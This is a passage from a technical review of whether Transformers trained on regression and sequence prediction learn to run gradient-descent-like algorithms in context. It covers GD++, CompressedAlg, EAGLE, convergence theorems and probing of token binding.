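The trained layer's loss converged to that of one gradient step on the cumulative loss $L_t$, and the two errors fell in the same way along the whole sequence as the context grew. The trained matrices showed the pattern of Proposition 1, and averaging them with the constructed ones barely hurt performance. Fitting the outputs perfectly required all the freedom in the construction, including a learned starting model $\Phi_0$ and a learned learning rate. The matrices also contained some faint extra structure, which the researchers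 attributed to a slightly modified loss. A layer trained on sequences that shrink over time, with eigenvalues between 0.3 and 0.9, again matched a single gradient step.

A control experiment makes these matches more convincing. The group generated every sequence with the same matrix, so only the starting point varied. The layer now did far better than a gradient step, its weights had less structure, and the group found no sign of Proposition 1 in them. The larger networks predicted well from very early in the sequence. This is what one would expect if training had stored the matrix in the slow weights, leaving nothing to fit during the forward pass. The comparison can therefore come out negative, and whether a linear attention layer learns to take a gradient step depends on its training data.

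### Deeper regression models and GD++

Stacks of layers generally outperform the same number of plain gradient steps because each layer can change the inputs that the next layer uses. The top-left block of $PW_V$ makes this change, and training can use it for the extra step in GD++. A one-layer network has no later layer to use the changed inputs, so the loss doesn't push the block away from its small initial values.

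The cleanest case is a two-layer looped network, which applies the same weights twice. Early in training, its fitted models resembled those of plain gradient descent. As its loss fell below that of two plain gradient descent steps, its models diverged from those of plain gradient descent and aligned with those of GD++, which has one more free parameter, $\gamma$. In a three-layer looped network, the diagonal entries of $PW_V$ for the ten input slots all had the same magnitude, as GD++ requires. Averaging the trained and constructed weights also worked for looped networks, including one that applied its layer ten times.

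The trained values of $\gamma$ make sense too. The group read them out of two-layer looped networks trained with different numbers of examples per prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Trained value of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.179 |
| 25 | 0.099 |
| 50 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.029 |

More examples make the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ larger, so the same correction needs a smaller $\gamma$. The group calculated that, with 25 examples, the condition number rises extremely sharply once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1. The value of $\gamma$ learned in training was just below this threshold.

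The evidence was less clear for a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer. GD++ with its own learning rate and $\gamma$ in every layer, ten numbers in total, matched the network's loss and its fitted models almost perfectly. The group chose those numbers to make GD++ perform well, not to imitate the network, which makes the match stronger evidence. But averaging the two models' weights raised the loss for all but some random starts. The group attributed this to the scale correction. They argued that dividing by the mean of a diagonal no longer aligns two networks when the layers are separate, because a change of scale in one layer affects what the next should do.

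That explanation is plausible, but nobody had a better correction to test it with. The five-layer result therefore rests on fitted models and predictions, and the agreement got worse far from the training range. The tests far from that range are also less informative than they look, because the group clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 in networks of more than two layers. They did this for both the Transformers and the gradient methods, so a diverging loss levels off. A twelve-layer network with four heads per layer and MLPs still behaved much like twelve steps of GD++, but the group showed this from its outputs, not its weights.

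### CompressedAlg: a short description without an interpretation

Von Oswald and colleagues gave a partial account of the weights in deep networks trained to predict the next token. Their six-layer linear model had four heads per layer and tokens of 40 components, so each head had two $40 \times 40$ matrix products, or 3,200 numbers. Most entries in the trained products were close to zero. The rest lay along the diagonals of $10 \times 10$ blocks, with roughly equal values within each block. The group replaced each of these blocks with its mean diagonal value times the identity matrix and set everything else to zero. The resulting formula, CompressedAlg, has 16 parameters per head, which reduces the whole network from 76,800 numbers to 384.

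They then retrained the network from the same starting weights and averaged it layer by layer with the compressed version. The average performed almost as well as the network, and the network's loss converged to that of CompressedAlg, so the compression keeps nearly everything that matters for prediction.

For a single layer, Proposition 1 specified the pattern of the weights before anyone looked at a trained layer. CompressedAlg, however, comes from the trained network, so its success in the averaging test shows that the network is simple, but not that it runs an algorithm predicted in advance. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that the formula is "convoluted", hard to interpret as mesa-optimization and hard to connect exactly to Proposition 2. They turned instead to linear probes, which are regressions that try to predict the intermediate results of Proposition 2 from the network's activations.

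The identity blocks are weaker evidence than they may seem. Random orthogonal matrices and Gaussian starting points favour no direction, so a network that treats all directions alike is a natural solution whatever algorithm it runs. Which blocks are nonzero and how their values change from layer to layer are more informative, but these patterns remain unexplained for the six-layer model.

### EAGLE: extracting the rule from a matrix-completion network

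Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, did find a readable rule in a deep linear network. Their task was to fill in the missing corner of a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & C \\ B & D \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network received $A$, $B$ and $C$, with zeros in place of $D$. In most experiments the whole matrix was $20 \times 20$ with rank 10, and $D$ was the $2 \times 2$ block at the bottom right. Because the whole matrix has the same rank as $A$, the visible blocks determine $D$. Regression is a special case in which each row of $A$ is an input, the same row of $C$ is its target, $B$ is the query and $D$ is the answer. The team gave the matrices a condition number of around 1,000 and added a little noise to half of them.

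Each row of the matrix was one token. A mask stopped the other tokens from attending to the incomplete rows, much as the regression construction keeps the query from attending to itself. The training loss was the squared error on $D$.

To extract the algorithm, the team simplified the trained network step by step and checked that it still worked. They first pruned each layer from eight heads to one, which barely affected the test error. Next they set to zero every weight smaller than 1.5 times the average magnitude in its matrix. Then they clustered the remaining weights and gave each cluster a single value. Counting zero, two distinct values were enough for the query-key product and three for the value-projection product. Both products were now diagonal, and each layer had three free numbers left.

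Multiplying out the attention formula with these matrices gives the rule that Lutz and colleagues call EAGLE:

$$\begin{aligned} A &\leftarrow A - a\,AA^\top A, & \qquad C &\leftarrow C - b\,AA^\top C,\\ B &\leftarrow B - a\,BA^\top A, & \qquad D &\leftarrow D - b\,BA^\top C. \end{aligned}$$

The updates on the left recondition the inputs and the query. Those on the right subtract from the targets what the model has learned so far and build up the negative of the answer in $D$. The three numbers in each layer affect the updates only through $a$ and $b$. In each layer, $a$ was about $1/\lVert A \rVert^2$ and $b$ about $1.9/\lVert A \rVert^2$, where $\lVert A \rVert$ is the largest singular value of $A$ on reaching that layer.

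The value of $a$ is fixed after training and matches the largest $\lVert A \rVert$ in a typical batch of 1,024 prompts. If $a$ were exactly $1/\lVert A \rVert^2$ for a given prompt, the update would eliminate the direction with the largest singular value. Most prompts have a smaller $\lVert A \rVert$, so the update doesn't eliminate any direction. The training loss sometimes spiked, and the team interprets the spikes as prompts with an unusually large $\lVert A \rVert$, on which the learned solver failed to converge. An iterative method with fixed step sizes should fail on such prompts.

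The team also ran EAGLE alongside the trained networks and compared the full matrix after each layer, over ten training runs. The mean squared difference stayed within 0.0006 per entry. This error is small but not negligible, since it corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.02, while entries of the input matrix are typically around 0.3. Comparing every intermediate state is a much stricter test than comparing only the final answer.

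### The same rule under tighter limits

Lutz and colleagues also trained two kinds of network with restricted heads. In one, they divided the data among several "machines", and each head could attend only to the data on its own machine. The heads could pass on everything they had, but after training they passed on only their updates to $C$ and $D$. Each machine ran the EAGLE update on its own $A$ and $B$, and the network averaged the results for the shared blocks.

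In the other case, they limited the queries and keys to five dimensions, too few to hold a full input. The trained weights acted like a random projection, which compresses the data before the EAGLE update and expands the result afterwards. The weights fit this interpretation less closely, because the rule requires the same projection in both weight products and the trained versions differed by 28 per cent after rescaling. EAGLE still reproduced the states of both kinds of network, with smaller errors than in the unrestricted case. Training on data with modest noise produced much the same weights.

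### One update, two names

When $D$ is a single number, EAGLE is the same update as GD++. The worked example is this update with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$. Lutz and colleagues accept that the two are the same but object to the name GD++ for two reasons. They argue that gradient descent searches for a parameter, while training gives the network no information that a parameter exists. They also consider the method closer to Newton–Schulz iteration, a classical way of inverting matrices, than to gradient descent.

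The objection about parameters seems weak. The one-layer construction shows that a gradient step on the weights and a matching change to the targets are two descriptions of the same calculation. Lutz and colleagues themselves give a version of EAGLE that updates an explicit weight matrix, and show that it makes the same predictions as the original at every step.

The comparison with Newton–Schulz has more to it. With $a = 1/(3\lVert A \rVert^2)$, and with $A$ rescaled after every layer so that its largest singular value is 1, each singular value $s$ changes according to

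$$s \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}(3s - s^3).$$

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.15, then 0.22, and reaches 0.998 after eight layers. The curvature in that direction starts at a hundredth of the maximum, and plain gradient descent may need hundreds of steps at that level. So most of the speed comes from reconditioning the data, and the term "gradient descent" is a poor guide to how fast the network converges. However, the trained coefficients differ somewhat from those in this formula, with $a$ about three times as large relative to $\lVert A \rVert^2$. The team's convergence theorem also uses the formula's smaller value.

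*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) provides related evidence from ordinary Transformers. It compares them with Newton's method for matrix inversion and finds similar convergence, including on noisy data. However, the noisy-regression result comes from the models' predictions, not their weights.

### Noisy data and a richer algorithm

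GD++'s fixed coefficients are a handicap when some prompts are much noisier than others. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained linear networks on prompts with 20 examples in 10 dimensions. The noise level was the same for all examples in a prompt but varied between prompts. The best ridge penalty grows with the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so the network has to estimate the noise from each prompt.

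Networks restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression that used one compromise noise level for all prompts. Unrestricted linear networks did much better. Only one ridge baseline, which had extra tuning, came close to them, even though the ridge baselines could invert matrices exactly.

The trained matrices were mostly diagonal, with some additional low-rank structure. To find out whether the extra structure mattered, Vladymyrov and colleagues trained new networks with diagonal matrices only, and the loss hardly changed. Four numbers then describe everything a layer does, however many heads it has:

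$$\begin{aligned} x_j &\leftarrow x_j + \omega_{xx} \sum_i x_i (x_i \cdot x_j) + \omega_{xy}\, y_j \sum_i y_i x_i,\\ y_j &\leftarrow y_j + \omega_{yx} \sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x_j) + \omega_{yy}\, y_j \sum_i y_i^2 . \end{aligned}$$

GD++ uses $\omega_{xx}$ to recondition the inputs and $\omega_{yx}$ to take the gradient step. The other two terms let the network respond to noise. A negative $\omega_{yy}$ shrinks the targets by an amount that depends on their total squared size, which noise increases. In this set-up, that total averages 220 when $\sigma = 1$ and 700 when $\sigma = 5$. Ridge regression shrinks the least-squares weights in a similar way, multiplying them by roughly 0.95 and 0.44 at those noise levels.

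The effect of $\omega_{xy}$ takes two layers to appear. It mixes the targets into the inputs, and in a simplified calculation the next gradient step then has an effective size proportional to

$$1 + \omega_{xy} \sum_i r_i^2 ,$$

where $r_i$ is the error of the least-squares fit on example $i$. With a negative $\omega_{xy}$, noisier prompts get smaller steps, which works much like stopping early to avoid fitting the noise. The equations also contain a term that resembles momentum, because one layer can store a gradient in the inputs for a later layer to use.

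These explanations are less direct than the interpretation of a one-layer network's weights, because Vladymyrov and colleagues work out what $\omega_{yy}$ and $\omega_{xy}$ do in special cases with most other terms set to zero, whereas a trained network uses all four at once. The diagonal networks show that this family of algorithms is good enough for the task, but not that the unrestricted networks run the same member of the family. Training doesn't always lead linear attention to GD++, however, since changing the data was enough to produce a different algorithm.

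### What the architecture guarantees before training

Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that in a linear attention network with regression tokens and a query that the other tokens can't attend to, every layer's prediction is a weight vector times the original query. This holds for any network weights, including random ones, so finding a linear model inside such a network is no evidence that training put it there. The weight vector can depend on the examples in complicated ways, and the evidence for a learned algorithm has to come from how that vector changes between layers. The theorem also explains why these networks need additions to handle nonlinear tasks, since by themselves they can't represent even the square of an input component.

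The one-layer and GD++ results pass this stricter test because they specify the change as well as the form of the prediction. EAGLE also passes, with a small remaining error. But in all of these experiments, each token contained both an input and its target. When von Oswald's group put inputs and targets in separate tokens, they could not train a network with only linear attention and had to use softmax in the first layer. The resulting two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two, which is consistent with the first layer being used to combine each input with its target.

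Softmax makes the weights harder to read even in a single layer. A layer with one softmax head could not match a gradient step, but a layer with two came much closer. Each head's query-key product had large off-diagonal entries, but these had opposite signs in the two heads and nearly cancelled, leaving roughly the diagonal matrix of the construction. This is the two-head correction that the group had derived for softmax. Even so, the two-head layer had trouble reaching the loss of gradient descent, and adding layer normalization to a linear network also worsened the match. The group guessed that these effects would be negligible in deep, wide Transformers, but did not test this by reading the weights of one.

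## Evidence from proofs about what training finds

Proofs can explain why the trained single layers matched a gradient step almost exactly, something a few training runs can't do. A theorem may identify the weights that minimise the training loss, show that gradient training reaches them, or establish for which data this happens. These are separate results, since a loss can have a good minimum that training never reaches.

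Most of the theorems idealise the base optimizer as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They use the loss averaged over all possible prompts instead of a sample, and they treat the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ as a single trainable matrix.

### Why the best single layer takes one gradient step

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) derives the optimal weights of one linear self-attention layer trained on regression. The inputs are Gaussian with any covariance $\Lambda$ (the matrix describing how widely the inputs spread in each direction), the true weights $w$ are standard Gaussian, and the targets have no noise.

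A short argument leads to the answer. The layer's prediction is a weight vector times the query, and this vector has the form

$$A \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i \;+\; \text{terms that contain no } y_i \text{ or only } y_i^2 ,$$

where training fixes the matrix $A$. A prompt with all its targets negated is just as likely as the original. Negating the targets flips the sign of the true weights and of the first term, but leaves the other terms as they were. On average those terms only add error, so the best layer sets them to zero.

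It remains to choose $A$. Without noise, the average of $y_i x_i$ equals $Sw$, where $S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ is the covariance within the prompt. Finding the $A$ that brings $ASw$ closest to $w$ is itself a least-squares problem, with the solution

$$A = \mathbb{E}[S]\;\mathbb{E}[S^2]^{-1} = \Gamma^{-1}, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I .$$

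The best layer therefore takes one gradient step from zero weights, preconditioned by $\Gamma^{-1}$. If the inputs spread equally in all directions, with $\Lambda = I$, the step is plain gradient descent with learning rate $N/(N+d+1)$. For ten examples in ten dimensions, the rate is 10/21 and the step leaves 52 per cent of the average squared error, even though the examples determine the true weights exactly.

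When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, $\Gamma^{-1}$ amplifies the gradient less than $\Lambda^{-1}$ would, especially in the low-variance directions. Suppose $\Lambda$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and each prompt has 20 examples. Preconditioning with $\Lambda^{-1}$ would multiply the gradient by 1 and 100 in the two directions, but the optimal layer multiplies it by about 0.9 and 16. With 2,000 examples, the 16 rises to 95. Ahn and colleagues compare the extra term in $\Gamma$ to a regularizer that matters most when examples are few. Unlike the reconditioning in GD++, which uses the inputs in the prompt, $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the same for every prompt.

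Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved a similar theorem with noisy targets. They assumed the true weights have covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, which makes the preconditioner an exact multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$. They also considered nonlinear targets, such as the outputs of random neural networks of any depth, with standard Gaussian inputs. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, as long as rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the output doesn't change the distribution of target functions.

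The nonlinear case shows how much the result depends on the architecture. Ridge regression would predict better than one gradient step, but it requires a matrix inverse that a single linear layer can't compute. The theorems show that one gradient step is the best algorithm such a layer can implement, but they give no reason to expect that a network able to implement more algorithms would learn gradient descent.

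### Whether training reaches the optimum

The loss is not convex, because the prediction multiplies two trained matrices together, so gradient flow could get stuck. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that it converges to the optimum above, given a suitable start. All the weights that could affect the prediction start at zero, except for one number in $PW_V$ and one block of $W_K^\top W_Q$. The block is a random matrix multiplied by its own transpose, and the overall scale must be small. This start keeps the sizes of the two trained matrices in balance throughout training. For $\Lambda = I$, the limit is the hand-built layer, up to the usual rescaling and with the learning rate fixed at $N/(N+d+1)$.

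They also showed that, with $N$ examples per training prompt and $M$ per test prompt, the trained layer's squared error on new prompts exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most order $1/M + 1/N^2$. Longer test prompts can't remove the second term, because the layer has learned a step suited to prompts of length $N$. In the ten-dimensional example, a layer trained on ten examples per prompt would shrink its predictions to about 48 per cent of the right value even if the test prompt were infinitely long.

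The same formula explains which changes in the data the layer tolerates. New weight vectors, noise and even nonlinear targets do little harm, since with long prompts the layer still approximates the best linear predictor. But if the covariance of the inputs changes from $\Lambda$ to $\Lambda'$, the fitted weights become roughly $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$, which explains the failure that von Oswald's group saw when they widened the input range. Zhang and colleagues proved that training on prompts with many different covariances doesn't fix this. In their experiments, however, large nonlinear Transformers were less affected by such shifts, which suggests that those models do more than take a step of fixed size.

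### Weaker guarantees for deeper networks

Less has been proved about stacks of layers. Ahn and colleagues first restricted each layer to a gradient step with its own preconditioner $A_\ell$. For two such layers, with symmetric preconditioners and $\Lambda = I$, they proved that some optimal network has diagonal preconditioners, which give each coordinate its own step size.

They studied critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, for any number of layers. A critical point may be a minimum or a saddle point that training later leaves. They proved that the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero within the family $A_\ell = a_\ell \Lambda^{-1}$. When they also let each layer transform the inputs, the corresponding family for $\Lambda = I$ is exactly GD++. The theorem thus identifies the algorithm that von Oswald's group had found in trained networks, but it doesn't show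 that GD++ is optimal or that training reaches it, and other critical points exist.

Ahn and colleagues filled part of the gap with experiments. They trained three-layer networks in five dimensions from random starting matrices, with the same zero blocks as in the theorems. The loss fell almost to zero, and the trained matrices approached the predicted family. In the version that could transform its inputs, the steps grew larger from layer to layer, as expected of GD++.

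### Next-token training and its data condition

The regression proofs do not apply to next-token training, because each element of a sequence depends on the ones before it. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked when gradient flow finds the one-step construction that von Oswald and colleagues had proposed for this setting.

The sequences follow $x_{t+1} = W x_t$, with a new $W$ for each sequence. $W$ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are random complex numbers of absolute value one, so each step rotates each coordinate by its own fixed angle. Each token already contains both $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, and a single causal linear attention layer predicts $x_{t+1}$. At the start of training, the trained parts of $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$ each have one nonzero block, $a_0 I$ and $b_0 I$ respectively.

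The decisive condition concerns the first element, $x_1$. Take any product of powers of up to four different coordinates of $x_1$. If at least one coordinate appears to the first power, the average of the product must be zero. Independent coordinates with mean zero satisfy this, provided the moments that enter the proof are finite. The condition ensures that the off-diagonal weights receive no gradient, so the blocks remain multiples of the identity and the whole training process reduces to two numbers:

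$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = b\,(c_2 - c_1 ab), \qquad \frac{db}{d\tau} = a\,(c_2 - c_1 ab),$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the moments of $x_1$ and the sequence length. Zheng and colleagues proved that $ab$ converges to $c_2/c_1$. The trained layer then takes one gradient step from zero on the squared error of all earlier transitions, with step size $ab/(t-1)$. For long training sequences, $ab$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^4]/\mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^6]$, where $x_{1j}$ is any one coordinate of $x_1$.

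So training finds the mesa-optimizer, but the mesa-optimizer may predict badly. On a long sequence, the terms from the other rotating coordinates average out, and the prediction for coordinate $j$ is the correct value times $ab\,x_{1j}^2$. If $x_1$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the fourth and sixth moments are $3\sigma^4$ and $15\sigma^6$, which gives $ab = 1/(5\sigma^2)$. Since $x_{1j}^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the layer recovers on average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. Large starting values dominate the squared error, so training leads to a step size small enough for them.

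Exact recovery needs a stronger condition, which common distributions such as the Gaussian do not meet. The condition holds when $x_1$ has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to $c$ or $-c$ for a fixed $c$, in which case $ab = 1/c^2$ and the prediction is correct. In regression training, one gradient step is enough for long prompts with Gaussian inputs, but here the curvature of the problem depends on $x_1$.

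To see what happens when the data condition fails, Zheng and colleagues fixed $x_1$ at a vector of ones. When they forced the off-diagonal weights to stay at zero, gradient flow still led to a model that performs a single gradient step. They proved that without this restriction, training does not end at plain gradient descent on the least-squares loss. They could not derive where it ends, but in simulations the two blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which suggests some form of preconditioning. This one counterexample doesn't prove that every violation of the condition has the same effect, but it shows that next-token training on linear sequences can produce something other than the proposed algorithm.

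On noisy sequences, no amount of training can save a single linear layer, because of the lower bound that Cole and colleagues proved. For $x_t = w x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$, the layer's error on long sequences vanishes only if

$$\alpha_1 w + \alpha_2 = -\frac{w(1-w^2)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ come from the layer's weights and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The left side is a straight line in $w$ and the right side a cubic, so they can agree for at most three values of $w$. Whether training finds the deeper networks that Cole and colleagues constructed remains open.

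### Many steps from one layer

A single layer can take more gradient descent steps if it runs more than once. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, let the network produce intermediate results before its final answer, as language models do in chain-of-thought reasoning. The task is to output the hidden weight vector itself. After each pass, the network appends its current estimate to the prompt as a new token, and the next pass starts from that estimate.

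In one pass, the best layer again takes a single gradient step with learning rate $N/(N+d+1)$, and its squared error is of order $d^2/N$. If it can use intermediate results, the same layer can take repeated gradient steps, each with learning rate $\eta$. When $N$ exceeds $d$ by a suitable logarithmic factor, the error falls below an inverse power of $d$ after a number of steps proportional to $\log d$. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient flow finds such a layer from a special initialization, in which the two trained blocks are symmetric and share their eigenvectors.

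However, each training sequence already lists the true gradient-descent estimates $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and the loss rewards the layer for predicting each one from the previous one. So the theorem shows that a layer can learn to imitate an algorithm from examples of its steps, which is a weaker result than showing that it can discover the algorithm from right answers alone. The result is still not trivial, because at test time the layer works from its own earlier estimates, and small errors could grow with each pass. Huang and colleagues proved that these errors stay under control, even when the input covariance differs from training, provided its eigenvalues lie safely within the range where gradient descent with rate $\eta$ converges. The layer can also run for more steps than it saw in training.

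Their second theorem concerns a looped network that is not shown the intermediate steps during training. The network applies one trained matrix $L$ times, and the loss depends only on its answer for the query. With $L$ of order $\log d$, gradient flow reaches a lower loss than any single linear layer can. The architecture still restricts what each loop can do.

### Classification and softmax

In regression, softmax gets in the way of gradient descent. In classification it can be exactly what the algorithm needs, as Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, discovered. The labels $y_i$ are now 1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane the input lies. A common loss for a candidate direction $\theta$ is

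$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}, \qquad z_i = y_i x_i .$$

Dividing its negative gradient by the loss itself gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}}{\sum_l e^{-\theta \cdot z_l}}\; z_i ,$$

and this is softmax attention with query $-\theta$ and with $z_i$ as both key and value. One head therefore takes one step of normalized gradient descent, with no approximation. The examples that $\theta$ classifies worst get the most attention. As layers accumulate, $\theta$ turns toward the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

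Zhang and Cao then analyzed what one such layer learns when trained to reproduce a single step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$. The inputs are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and all weights start at zero. Training again reduces to two numbers, and the layer converges to normalized gradient descent with a learning rate of about $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$. Zhang and Cao conclude that Transformers may learn algorithms that differ from the ones they are trained to reproduce.

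That reading seems generous. In high dimensions the loss at a random starting direction is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so multiplying the normalized step by this factor nearly gives the ordinary step. The two algorithms therefore almost coincide on the training data, and the softmax performs the normalization in any case. They differ noticeably only when the trained layer runs in a loop and the loss falls. The normalization is useful there because ordinary gradient steps shrink along with the loss. For the looped network, Zhang and Cao bound the error in the direction of $\theta$ by a term that falls as $1/L$ in the number of loops $L$ plus a term of order $d/N$, up to logarithms. The bound covers a broad class of input distributions, not only the Gaussian ones used in training.

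*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves that gradient flow converges for one layer with several softmax heads, trained on several regression tasks at once. Ahn and colleagues replaced the softmax with ReLU, a simpler nonlinearity that sets negative attention scores to zero. For $\Lambda = I$, they found an optimal layer of the same form as before, with a different learning rate.

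### Which assumptions carry the results

None of these theorems covers a deep softmax Transformer that starts from ordinary random weights and learns to predict the next token. The four main convergence results for single layers all use merged key and query matrices, but they differ in other ways:

| | Training data | Starting weights | What the layer learns to predict | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
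| Zhang and colleagues | Gaussian inputs, any covariance | One number and one random block, both small | The query's target | Linear |
| Zheng and colleagues | Rotating sequences that meet the moment condition | Two multiples of the identity | The next element | Linear |
| Huang and colleagues | Standard Gaussian inputs | Two blocks with shared eigenvectors | Each gradient-descent estimate | Linear |
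| Zhang and Cao | Gaussian inputs, equal spread | All zero | One gradient step | Softmax |

The proofs depend most on their assumptions about data. Symmetry removes unwanted terms from the gradient, and Gaussian moments give the exact step size. Researchers have relaxed the assumptions about targets more than those about inputs, as in Mahankali and colleagues' theorem on nonlinear functions. Zheng and colleagues' condition extends beyond Gaussian distributions but still requires symmetry.

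The proofs are tractable because they assume special starting weights, but these may matter less in practice. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their simulations from Gaussian random weights, the trained blocks were still diagonal but had different step sizes in different dimensions. The test results didn't change, and the models still failed to recover sequences whose initial values were Gaussian.

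Merging the key and query matrices doesn't change which layer is optimal, since the output depends only on their product, but it does affect how training gets there. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), Yedi Zhang, Singh and colleagues found markedly different learning trajectories for merged and separate matrices in *Training dynamics of in-context learning in linear attention* (2025). *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that with merged matrices, there are two sets of weights where training can stall. One lies near small starting weights, and the loss drops when training moves from it to the other. In the same paper's analysis, heads with separate matrices learn one at a time.

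*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) builds on the 2025 work and keeps the matrices separate. When training starts from small, specially aligned weights, the layer learns only how strongly to scale the data along each of its fixed principal directions. Training can reach the same end point whether the matrices are merged or separate. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) found similar diagonal solutions in both cases when training data were plentiful, but separate matrices generalized better when data were scarce.

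That last comparison matters because real training sets are finite, while most of the proofs average over infinitely many prompts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyses a finite number of training tasks, with a penalty on large weights. However, it adds a simplification by fixing the value matrix at the identity, and it keeps linear attention and merged matrices.

The base optimizer can also change the path training takes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies an idealised form of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across directions. All the heads of a linear attention layer learn at the same time under this idealised form.

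## Evidence from activations: standard Transformers trained to predict sequences

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained standard deep Transformers to predict sequences. The trained matrices had some diagonal structure, but that alone doesn't identify an algorithm, so the group examined the activations, the vectors the network computes while reading a sequence. They used their constructions to work out which intermediate results should appear in the activations, then looked for them.

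The networks follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalization. The main version has seven layers with four heads each. Each input token contains one element of the sequence, so the network has to form its own pairs of inputs and targets.

### The sequences

Each sequence comes from a state $h_t$ that changes at every step, and the network sees an observation $s_t$ of that state:

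$$h_{t+1} = W^* f^*(h_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad s_t = C^* h_t + \text{noise}.$$

The first state is random. $W^*$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so the sequences don't explode or die out. There are three versions of the task:

| Task | What the network sees | How the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed, linear | The whole state, usually 10 numbers | Multiplication by $W^*$ |
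| Partly observed, linear | 5 random mixtures of 15 hidden numbers | Multiplication by $W^*$ |
| Nonlinear | The whole state, 10 numbers | A small random neural network, then $W^*$ |

Von Oswald and colleagues drew a new $W^*$ for every sequence, and a new $C^*$ in the partly observed task, so a network could not succeed by memorization. In the fully observed task, $-W^*$ is exactly as likely as $W^*$, so a network that ignores the earlier elements can do no better than always predicting zero. Using those elements allows far better predictions. Without noise, eleven consecutive elements give ten input-target pairs, which are normally enough to determine a $10 \times 10$ matrix. Good predictions late in a sequence therefore show that the network has learned something from that sequence, but not how it did so.

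### Token binding

If the trained networks work like the constructions for sequences, an early layer has to combine each element with the one before it. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with linear probes. After the first attention layer, a probe on the token at position 50 could recover the element at position 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for older elements.

The attention weights fit this result. On average over 2,048 sequences, the heads in the first layer attended almost entirely to the current token and the one before it. They did so regardless of what the tokens contained, so they must find the previous token by its position. The group also computed how strongly the first layer's output responds to a small change in each input token, and found that it responds mainly to changes in the same two tokens.

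*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* shows when binding develops in the two-layer network that received inputs and targets in separate tokens and ended up matching one gradient step. This network needed about ten times as much training as one given ready-made pairs. Shortly before its loss fell to the level of gradient descent, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token but stayed insensitive to all the others. This order is what one would expect if the second layer can't take its gradient step until the first has assembled the pairs. The group's hand-built weights bind tokens with linear attention, but the trained network needed softmax in its first layer, so the obstacle to binding with linear attention seems to lie in training.

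The algorithm that the next layer learns depends on whether the tokens are combined. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) studied a single linear attention layer on sequences of the form $s_{t+1} = W s_t$. They used orthogonal matrices that commute, so they all rotate the same planes and differ only in the angles. With combined tokens, the trained layer took one step of gradient descent. With single-element tokens, the best layer of a restricted type used a different solution, in which the positional encoding captures trigonometric relations in the data.

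Token binding is solid evidence that the networks prepare pairs of consecutive tokens, but weak evidence about how they use those pairs. Induction circuits start with the same copying, and exact least squares would need the pairs as much as gradient descent does.

### Hidden states and longer memory

The partly observed task gives a more specific prediction, because there one earlier element is not enough. Take a point that moves around a circle by a fixed angle $\theta$ per step, and suppose that the network sees only its horizontal coordinate. One observation doesn't reveal which way the point is moving, but two do:

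$$s_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta \; s_t - s_{t-1} .$$

This is a linear rule with two inputs, and a network that doesn't know $\theta$ can fit it to the sequence by regression.

The general case works the same way. Stack the latest $k$ observations into one vector $z_t$. Without noise,

$$z_t = O_k\, h_{t-k+1}, \qquad O_k = \begin{pmatrix} C^* \\ C^* W^* \\ \vdots \\ C^* (W^*)^{k-1} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_{t+1} = O_k W^* h_{t-k+1} .$$

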